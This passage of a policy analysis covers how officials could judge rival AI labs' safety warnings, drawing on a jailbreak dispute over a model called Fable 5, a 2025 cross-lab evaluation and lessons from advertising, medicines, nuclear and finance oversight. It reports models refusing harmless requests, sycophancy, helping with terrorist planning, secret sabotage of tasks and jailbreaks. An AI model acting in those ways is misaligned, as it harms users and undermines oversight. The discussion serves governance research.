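Nobody has measured the real rates, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 5 per cent of new frontier models pose a serious danger, and that a rival flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the rival flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 harmless models. Only 40 of its 230 warnings are right, so a model it has flagged has about a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous.

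That is more than three times the original 5 per cent, so officials would be foolish to ignore it, even though the model is still probably harmless.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests all 230 models, detecting 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 36 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 65 per cent chance of being dangerous. For a model that isn't flagged, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, lower than before the rival complained.

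The result depends heavily on how often the rival raises false alarms:

| Share of harmless models the rival warns about | Chance of danger after its warning | Chance after the independent test agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 88% |
| 20% | 17% | 65% |
| 50% | 8% | 43% |

A company that would lose money by raising a false alarm, as Amazon would have, may belong in the first row, while one about to launch a competing model may belong in the last. Even in the last row, which sceptics seem to have in mind, a good independent test makes up for much of the rival's exaggeration.

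Good tests are hard to find, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. Anthropic warned in November that testing a model with single prompts may not reveal how it behaves over a longer conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. If the laboratory's test detected only 70 per cent of dangerous models and gave false alarms for 30 per cent of harmless ones, a positive result would raise the 17 per cent to about 33 per cent instead of 65.

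The calculation also assumes that the laboratory does not repeat the rival's mistakes. If it only reruns the rival's prompts and gets the same answers, it confirms how the model responds but not that the responses are dangerous. In the Fable 5 dispute, such a test would have shown that Amazon's bypass worked, but not whether the bypass mattered, given that weaker models could do the same things.

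### Why five callers may count as one

Officials reportedly heard from at least five other companies before they acted against Fable 5. If each company had made its own discovery and their mistakes were unrelated, five warnings would, at the rates in the illustration, raise the chance of danger from 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

But suppose one company makes a discovery and tells four others, who then call the government. They would call whether the discovery was right or wrong, so their calls add no evidence and the chance stays at 17 per cent. If the four rerun the prompts first, their calls add some evidence, because they can rule out that the first company invented or misrecorded its result. They may still repeat any mistake it made about how serious the result is.

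Officials can find out whether rivals discovered a danger separately or are repeating the same claim by asking each company what it tested, when, and where it first heard of the problem. Even separate discoveries may not be fully independent, because companies losing customers to the same product all have a reason to judge it harshly.

### The 2025 exchange

The best public record of how rivals behave as testers comes from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's API, the interface outside programmers use, with some of the outer filters relaxed. It then compared the results with those of its own models. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as history.

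Anthropic's main test used one copy of Claude to play a user in thousands of simulated conversations and another to score the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as for help planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, but o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios. Bowman and colleagues found no severe misalignment in any model from either company.

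OpenAI found that Claude was very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, it refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered more often and made up more facts.

The companies do not seem to have been trying to hurt each other with these findings. Anthropic reported that its own models were much better than OpenAI's at secretly sabotaging a task, though it attributed most of the gap to its testing tools. But both companies had reasons for restraint. They had agreed to the exercise, each held results about the other, they compared findings before publishing, and neither was asking a government to act. A company that reports a competitor in the week of a launch has none of these reasons.

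The exchange also showed how well-meaning rivals can get things wrong. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and when it used them on OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of conversations. It could not see the models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, which did not work with its tools. OpenAI had developed one set of hostile prompts by attacking its own models, so the prompts could have missed weaknesses particular to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do about as well as o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both companies warned against using the results for precise comparisons.

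Neither company disputed the other's main findings. OpenAI replied that the results on misuse broadly matched its own priorities and that GPT-5, which it had since released, was much better. Anthropic found that its next model, Opus 4.1, had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. To reduce sycophancy, it also changed the standing instructions it gave its models. The warnings were right in that the developers recognised the faults, but both companies were probably already working on them. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of Amazon's finding but still blocked the technique.

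### Attempts to repeat it

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 shutdown, Elon Musk proposed that developers routinely give competitors a week or two to test each major new model before release. The government would act only if a company was not working to address a problem that a rival had flagged (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would have been a considerable change, because even the members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with one another. Musk did not explain who would judge whether a developer was doing enough.

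Musk repeated the idea at a conference in September, this time including three or four Chinese companies. Competitors would run a standard set of tests on one another's models and warn of anything that concerned them. Musk argued that the system might be imperfect but would be far more likely to find problems than companies testing their own models. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he acknowledged that his rivals had not agreed.

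A week later, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the main terms as API access for both companies and a promise not to keep data from the tests. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* presented the negotiations as ongoing. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed an account in which the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

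Ehsan's version better fits the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which opens by describing a possible solution from "the recent past". In mid-September OpenAI confirmed only that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a signed agreement or a second set of results.

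Nobody has explained why the talks failed, if they did, but Ehsan describes several risks that would worry a company's lawyers. Testing shows a competitor where a model is weak and gives it large numbers of the model's answers, which it could use to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 over a similar worry, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used it while building new GPT models.

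Musk said a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A developer can avoid having a written record of such a warning by refusing the tests, so Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless it is compulsory for everyone.

The promise to delete test data would help against distillation, but it could make a warning hard to prove. If the tester has deleted its transcripts and the developer disputes what they contained, officials would have only the two companies' accounts to go on. A neutral laboratory could keep a sealed copy of the transcripts as evidence.

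### Testers who are not competitors

The leading developers have turned to outside evaluators. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to some of its internal models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No competitor is likely to get that much access. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's.

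Unlike a rival, such evaluators may be too kind to the developer. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A rival can test a public model without the developer's money and publish the results without its approval.

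If a competitor reports a danger and an evaluator with a reason to be lenient confirms it, neither one's bias explains the result, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two rivals.

Some testers are less dependent on any one developer. Gray Swan, a security start-up, says it funds its own public comparisons of different companies' models and controls the conclusions. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia but does not seem to favour the company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that one of Nvidia's models did worst in Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material. Officials who receive a rival's warning could first look at comparisons like these, although a general test may miss a new jailbreak.

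### Making warnings more honest

The simplest safeguard is to require evidence that someone else can check. The rival would hand over its exact prompts, the model version and settings, the full transcripts, and how many attempts failed and how many worked. A jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts is a different finding from one that works every time. The rival should also try the same task on older and competing models, including its own, to find out whether the danger is new.

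The 2025 exchange suggests further precautions. People need to read the transcripts, since an automatic grader can make a model look worse than it is. Where possible, graders should not know whose model they are marking. The developer should see the evidence before officials draw conclusions, because it may recognise a fault in the test that outsiders would miss. To avoid publishing a working method for building a weapon, the rival could give the full evidence to the developer and a government laboratory and release only a summary.

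Officials could also require rivals to disclose their commercial interests: investments in the developer, competing products, planned launches and any contracts that depend on the outcome. Officials would then know which interests might have influenced a warning, but not how much to discount it. Amazon had commercial reasons both for and against giving a warning in June, and a list of its interests would not have shown which mattered more to Jassy.

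Penalties are harder to get right, since fines for failed complaints also deter honest companies. A narrower rule would punish only recklessness, such as hiding failed attempts or calling a danger unique without trying the task on any other model. Officials could prove recklessness more easily than bad faith, because they would only need to check what the company had tested and what it had left out. They could also record how each company's past warnings turned out, but with so few frontier developers, it might take years to tell a careless company from an unlucky one.

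### Making rivals share the bill

These rules would discourage bad warnings but give no one a reason to make good ones. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to supply that reason. He proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other developers must cover the rest. He models this on US insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers help pay a failed member's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

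The developer in the earlier example, with $2 billion in assets, would not spend $100 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Under Friedman's plan, the other developers would owe the remaining $98 billion. A rival with a 20 per cent share would owe $19.6 billion, so its expected loss would be $196 million. That rival would be better off paying for the whole $100 million fix itself.

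So developers would have a reason to look for dangers in one another's models and to share safety tools. Friedman expects they might also agree on common practices and outside audits, or insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Safer companies could then get more cover or pay less for it.

Shared liability would probably make rivals report more real dangers, but it would do little to prevent false alarms. A rival would still gain customers if officials suspended a competitor's model, and fear of a $19.6 billion bill might lead it to complain on weaker evidence. Officials would therefore still need rules on evidence alongside Friedman's plan.

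It also depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims cannot prove which model helped an attacker, there are no damages to share. Sharing damages could even discourage written warnings. Where victims have to prove carelessness, a rival's letter would help them win, and the rival would then have to pay part of the damages. A phone call would be safer for the rival but much less useful to officials.

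Another worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman mainly answers that other developers would pay only after the responsible one had run out of money. But bankrupting a developer could interrupt its safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology, so he also considers making the others pay sooner and having the developer repay them over time. He argues that any remaining temptation to be reckless would give rivals more reason to watch. That is true only if they can see what the developer is doing, and they usually cannot see unreleased models.

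The formula for dividing the bill uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. A large, careful developer could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one. Spending more on safety would not reduce a developer's share unless the formula also measured safety, which testers find difficult to do.

Even the whole industry might not have enough money to pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. His plan would also give companies a strong reason to press a careless rival to change, but no power over one that refused to listen. They could deny it cover under a mutual insurance scheme, but a developer willing to go uninsured could keep selling its model.

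## What competitor complaints in advertising and medicines show

When a competitor ignores their objections, American advertisers and British drug companies have long been able to complain to an industry body, which rules on the evidence. If the competitor still won't cooperate, the body can refer the case to a government agency.

### Challenging an advertisement

In the United States, the industry body is the National Advertising Division (NAD), which has judged the truth of national advertising for more than 50 years. It is part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit independent of government. Any company or non-governmental organization can file a challenge, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD’s Challenge Process*. NAD also opens about a fifth of its cases itself.

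Suppose a toothpaste maker advertises that its product whitens teeth in a week, and a competitor thinks the claim is false. The competitor writes to NAD, identifying the claim, explaining why it is misleading and attaching any supporting tests or surveys. It also pays a fee based on its annual revenue. For complex cases in 2025, the fee ran from $24,000 for companies with revenue under $250 million to $63,200 for those above $5 billion, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's blog post *NAD Announces Increases to Filing Fees for 2025* (2024). Standard cases are cheaper. BBB National Programs' *Filing Tracks at a Glance*, which predates the 2025 increase, lists fees of $8,000 to $45,000.

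The toothpaste maker must then produce evidence for its claim, which it should have had when it first ran the advertisement. If it has no adequate test, it loses, even if the competitor has not proved that the toothpaste fails to whiten teeth.

NAD can decide a single, well-defined issue in 20 business days, from a five-page letter and no more than five exhibits. A standard case allows unlimited evidence, two rounds of written argument and a round of meetings, and should take four to six months, according to BBB National Programs' *Eligible Claims*. A losing advertiser has an automatic right to appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, while a losing challenger needs permission from the board's chair (Kelley Drye's *NARB Filing Fees to Increase This Month* (2018)). In 2025 the board upheld NAD's decision in all eight appeals it heard.

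### When an advertiser refuses

NAD cannot fine advertisers or order them to withdraw an advertisement. Advertisers take part voluntarily, and its decisions are recommendations. But if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation, NAD refers the case to a government agency, usually the FTC, and announces the referral in a press release. According to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the FTC gives these referrals priority, and the advertiser can expect a call from the FTC lawyer handling the case.

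NAD closed 143 cases in 2025 and referred 12 of them to the government, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors had brought ten of those 12. The 143 cases include 24 reviews of whether an advertiser had complied with an earlier decision, and four of those reviews ended in a referral. The National Law Review describes compliance as generally quite high.

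One of the four concerned Rascals, a diaper brand. Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, had challenged its advertising in a case that depended partly on what Rascals had to disclose. NAD reported in April 2025 that Rascals should change or drop claims. It then reviewed whether the company had done so, and reported in November that it had referred the case. Other cases moved faster. The company Simple Hair Color lost in March, and its case went to the government in April. Procter & Gamble also won a case against the soap maker Dr. Squatch in July, and NAD closed its compliance review in October without a referral.

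It is unclear what the FTC did with the 12 cases. A call from a government lawyer carries no penalty, and the FTC may well decide that an exaggerated claim about diapers is not worth a lawsuit. People in the industry still think the threat matters. Conference papers for the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2019) describe it as a key part of the system's success. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) quotes Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, as saying that if he were a marketer he would take NAD's decisions "quite seriously".

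The threat may not need to be strong, because complying is usually easy. An advertiser that loses a complaint rewrites a slogan and keeps selling the product. An AI developer that had to withdraw its best model would have far more reason to refuse and risk government action.

### How competitors use the system

In 2025 NAD ruled on 65 new challenges by competitors. In 60 of them, the advertiser had to change or drop at least some of its claims. In the other five, it had enough evidence for all its claims.

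So competitors' complaints about advertising are rarely baseless. The fee probably discourages weak complaints, and a company can study an advertisement and gather evidence before it files. But in many of the 60 cases the challenger won only in part. The advertiser also had to prove its claims, and rivals' warnings about AI models would probably do worse if the rival had to prove the danger.

The fee does not stop every weak complaint. Three of the five challenges that failed completely came from GuruNanda, an oral-care company that challenged Procter & Gamble's Crest products four times. Procter & Gamble supported all its claims in those three cases.

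Fear of retaliation clearly does not stop the large American phone companies from complaining about one another. The 2025 decisions include 11 new challenges among AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Each company filed at least two, and seven were against T-Mobile. NAD referred one of AT&T's complaints against T-Mobile to the government in December. However, these companies risk only having to reword an advertisement, and AI developers that could lose a product for several weeks might be more cautious.

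### A complaint between British drug companies

The British system covers how companies promote prescription medicines, mainly to doctors and other health professionals. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade association, agreed its first code in 1958. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to run the code independently. According to the current edition, ABPI (2024), the code binds ABPI members and more than 60 other companies have accepted it, so it covers virtually every drug company operating in the UK.

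Suppose company B believes that company A is telling doctors its drug works better than the trials showed. Before complaining to the PMCPA, B must tell A that it plans to do so and offer to discuss the matter at a senior level. The PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* describes the usual process. B telephones A, then sends written details of each point and the clause of the code it thinks A has broken. A normally has ten working days to reply, but the two companies can agree on less time if public health or safety is at stake. If A does not reply within a reasonable time, B can treat this as a refusal to talk.

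A can change its material without admitting that it broke the code. The code does not cover promises that A makes in these talks, but if A breaks one, B can make a formal complaint, according to PMCPA's *Compliance with intercompany undertakings*. If the talks fail and B decides to complain, its chief executive must authorize the complaint, and B must attach the correspondence.

A then has 15 working days to respond. One PMCPA official prepares the case, and a panel of at least two other people decides it. B has to prove that A probably broke the code, whereas at NAD the advertiser has to support its claims. The PMCPA relies mostly on what the two companies submit and does not investigate for itself.

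If the panel rules against A, the company has five working days to promise in writing that it has stopped and will take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. Either side can instead appeal to a board with an independent, legally qualified chair. The board includes drug company executives, but independent members must outnumber them in every case, and nobody whose company is involved can take part.

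The companies also pay for each allegation they lose. In 2025 the charge for ABPI members was £5,000 per allegation if they accepted the panel's ruling and £13,000 if they appealed and lost, according to the PMCPA. If B made five allegations and proved two, and both companies accepted the ruling, A would pay £10,000 and B would pay £15,000. These charges are meant to cover costs and are not fines. They are too small to deter an honest drug company from complaining, but they give B a reason to leave out its weakest allegations.

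### Sanctions and the medicines regulator

For serious breaches, the appeal board can order an audit, make a company recover material it has handed out, require a correction, or publicly reprimand the company. It can also recommend that the ABPI suspend or expel a member. Complaints received in 2024 led to two audits and two public reprimands. As of late May 2026, no complaint received from 2022 onwards had led to a recommendation to suspend or expel a company.

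The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the government regulator, accepts that the PMCPA handles complaints about companies that follow the code. If a company outside the ABPI does not accept the PMCPA's authority, the complaint goes to the MHRA. If such a company accepts the code but later defies the procedure and withdraws, the appeal board can tell the MHRA that the PMCPA is no longer responsible for it.

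The MHRA can also complain to the PMCPA about an advertisement that affects the safe use of a medicine. The company then has only five working days to respond. If the panel upholds the complaint, the company must suspend the advertisement immediately, even if it plans to appeal.

Drug companies rarely complain about one another formally. They brought nine of the 100 cases that went ahead in 2025, five of 119 in 2024 and two of 130 in 2023. Health professionals and members of the public brought many more. The compulsory talks may settle most disputes between companies, or companies may prefer not to start disputes. The figures cannot show which, because the PMCPA does not hear about disputes that companies settle privately.

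The system's main weakness is that it is slow. *2025 Annual Report*, by the PMCPA's chief executive, Fell (2026), says complaints received in 2024 took an average of 52 weeks to complete. The average for 2025 complaints was 34 weeks by the end of June 2026, but it will rise because 23 of the 100 were still open. Companies have strict deadlines, but the panel has none for its ruling. The PMCPA also has to sort through complaints that anyone can send. Of the 262 it received in 2025, 70 were not about a drug company.

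### What an AI industry body could borrow

The easiest rule to copy would be the one that makes companies talk to each other first. Under a rule like the PMCPA's, Amazon would have had to put its finding about Fable 5 in writing, offer talks between senior staff and give Anthropic a fixed time to answer before going to the government. Ten working days would be too long if the danger was serious, but even a two-day deadline would have produced a written reply that officials could have read before making any calls of their own.

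Letting a company make changes without admitting fault would also help. Anthropic eventually blocked Amazon's technique while still maintaining that it was minor. A developer might fix a flaw sooner if it knew nobody could use the fix as proof that the model had been dangerous.

Thomas's proposal for an industry body under government supervision does not say whether independent directors would outnumber those from the companies. The PMCPA's appeal board offers a model, but it needs at least three industry members at each meeting, and it can find them because Britain has many drug companies. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so almost any executive on a similar panel would work for a direct competitor of the accused company. An AI panel would probably have to consist entirely of independent members, including engineers who no longer have a financial interest in any developer.

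Such a panel would also need a rule on who has to prove what. NAD's approach would be unfair if applied to a general accusation of danger, because no developer can prove that its model is safe in every situation. But a rival should not have to prove that the developer's other safeguards would fail, because it cannot see them. A fairer rule would require the rival to show that its jailbreak works and what output it produces. If the developer replied that its monitoring would catch an attacker, or that weaker models could produce the same output, it would have to provide the evidence.

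The most useful feature of both systems may be that refusing to cooperate has a known consequence. Before making a referral, NAD only has to establish that the advertiser would not take part or comply, not how much harm the advertisement does. The same rule for AI would cover a developer that answers a warning on time but then rejects the recommended fix. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers sets no penalty for that.

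But a referral is useful only if the agency that receives it has a law to apply. NAD follows the FTC's truth-in-advertising standards, and the British code reflects UK law on promoting medicines. No US federal law specifies how strong a model's safeguards must be, so if an industry body referred a developer to the government today, officials would have to improvise.

A rival can already use NAD for a narrower complaint about AI, because NAD judges advertising for any product. In 2025 it reviewed advertising for Apple Intelligence and Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own initiative. In one AI case, it recommended changing a claim about productivity because the supporting study had measured only whether people felt more productive. If a developer advertised that its safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attacks, a competitor could ask NAD to examine the evidence. NAD could recommend changing the claim,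 but it could not decide whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

### Why an AI case would be harder

The PMCPA rules on how a company promotes a medicine, while the MHRA decides whether the medicine is safe enough to sell. An AI industry body would have to judge the product itself, and Britain does not leave that job to the drug industry when it comes to medicines.

The evidence would also be harder to assess. An advertisement is public, its wording stays the same while an advertising panel considers it, and panel members can check whether the study behind a claim supports it. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the developer may change the model before the hearing. An AI panel would therefore need people to run its own tests, rather than relying on the two companies' submissions as the PMCPA does.

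It would also have to keep much of that evidence secret. The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case, naming the company and the medicine, and fear of bad publicity is part of what makes companies careful. A full report on a working jailbreak would teach others to use it, but leaving out the method would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the ruling was fair.

Delay also usually matters less in advertising. If NAD takes five months to rule on a toothpaste claim, some customers waste their money. Misleading promotion of a medicine can injure patients, so the PMCPA's panel can suspend material while an appeal is pending. But the panel had not used this power in any case arising from complaints received between 2022 and 2025. The British record therefore provides little evidence of how well an industry body would handle an emergency.

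Even NAD's fastest procedure would have been too slow for the Fable 5 dispute. If Amazon had filed a complaint on 11 June, the day its chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary, a decision would have been due in the second week of July at the earliest. By then Fable 5 was back on sale. The average British case would have taken longer than the few months in which a developer recovers much of a model's cost.

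More staff would speed up decisions. The PMCPA reduced its backlog from 155 cases at the start of 2025 to 65 by the end of June 2026, partly by adding panel members. It spent about £2.9 million in 2025, and charges to companies covered more than half of that. Frontier developers could easily afford a permanent panel ready to meet within a day. The technical work would still take time. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took two weeks to review Amazon's report, which covered a single finding about one model.

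## What peer inspection in nuclear power, finance and chemicals shows

The advertising and medicines bodies mostly wait for a complaint and then judge the papers the two companies send in. An industry can also send inspectors. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and a private regulator examines American brokers. Chemical companies tried for years to raise one another's standards without outside inspection.

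### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, notes that the public's reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

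The nuclear operators had learned that a careless company could ruin a careful one. Rees, who interviewed well over a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with a large part in making the industry safer. Unlike AI developers, the operators had the advantage of government regulation that limited competition between them, so a utility that lent its best engineer to a struggling plant was not usually helping a competitor.

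### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

When the oil spill commission described the system, a team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO matched industry salaries, which government inspectorates often cannot do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million.

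INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president gathers the operators' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain the grade to the group. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives may then offer to lend staff to that company.

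A bad grade also costs money. The operators insure their plants with a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with the best grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. None had ever tried, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

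### What INPO tells the government

INPO does not publish its reports. A citizens' group, Retire Nine Mile One, once complained to a senator that INPO also did not have to share its findings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down.

NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO sets out a compromise, though it is not legally binding. INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plant, and NRC managers can read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC leaves INPO to get most problems fixed, and takes up a finding itself only if the safety problem is significant and the NRC has no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties. If a utility discovers a violation through an INPO inspection, the NRC treats it as one the utility found itself.

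The Frontier Model Forum fears that AI companies will stop sharing findings if sharing leads to penalties. The nuclear agreement addresses this by keeping routine findings out of enforcement while still allowing serious ones to lead to it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991) points out that many INPO findings are not violations anyway, because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's minimum rules.

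### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the system was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive, so he wrote again. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction, Pate went to Philadelphia to raise his concerns in private.

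The government was pressing the company too. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 for a series of operator errors and criticised the operators' complacency. The agency's top staff official wrote to the chief executive that month, and its chairman met him privately in November. INPO inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Neither INPO nor the NRC had yet discovered the worst problem, which was that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers about the operators' behaviour, without result, and then went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the tip to 24 March 1987. Investigators confirmed it within days, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement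 Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). On 31 March the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running.

The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted this order. The NRC's papers and Pate's own letter show that the engineers' tip did.

INPO became much more forceful once the plant had closed. At the company's request it formed a panel of five industry advisers, but in August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but that the improvements would not last, because head office had not changed. The NRC was not satisfied, and in September its chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO rated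 the plant 5 again that autumn. When its inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December INPO asked the company for the records of its internal investigation. The company refused at first, but agreed after Pate insisted in a long telephone call. Witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

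Pate then wrote to the board on 11 January 1988, calling the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He complained that the company had punished operators but nobody at head office, and asked the chief executive to send copies of the letter to the plant's insurer, its co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January, with a covering letter that accepted responsibility but said Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. That August the NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million and smaller fines for 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

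INPO had recognised that management was failing more than two years before the shutdown, which is a point in favour of peer inspection. But its grades and private meetings did not change the company while the plant was running. The oil spill commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for over a year after its first 5. The NRC had done little better with letters and a fine, the middle layers of the enforcement pyramid. The company became vulnerable only after the shutdown, because it then needed the NRC's permission to reopen, and that made a damning letter from its own industry much harder to ignore.

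The industry has had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since then, and the commission credits INPO with part of the improvement. Nobody can say how large that part is, because the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout.

### FINRA and the power to expel

FINRA, the model for several of the AI plans, employs its own examiners rather than having brokers inspect one another as nuclear operators do. Its board includes people from the industry, but FINRA requires public members to outnumber them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

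FINRA's power comes from federal securities law, which allows a private association to regulate its members under the SEC's supervision. Almost every firm that trades securities has to join. Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of the business, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. Members can ask the SEC to review most of FINRA's decisions. FINRA has no power over outsiders, so if it suspects a company director of insider trading, for instance, it refers the case to the SEC.

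The case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, shows that a member can resist FINRA for years. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* describes the dispute, which began in 2019 when FINRA accused the firm of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found against Alpine, barred it permanently, told it to pay back more than $2.3 million and ordered it to stop the violations. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. In April 2023, with the appeal still pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a faster procedure.

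In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can exercise government power only if a public agency keeps the final say. Without the court's order, the SEC could have reviewed the expulsion only after it took effect. Alpine would have had to close its securities business, and a later ruling in its favour could not have undone that, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The court did not restrict FINRA's other penalties in this way.

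FINRA then changed its rules so that an expulsion takes effect only after the SEC has finished its review or the firm has missed the deadline to request one, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member*. In March 2025 FINRA's appeals body upheld Alpine's expulsion but put it on hold pending SEC review, as InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reported. Alpine applied for that review in April. By December the SEC had changed the timetable three times, at least twice at Alpine's request, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). In June 2026, seven years after FINRA's original complaint, the SEC's public file still listed only procedural orders.

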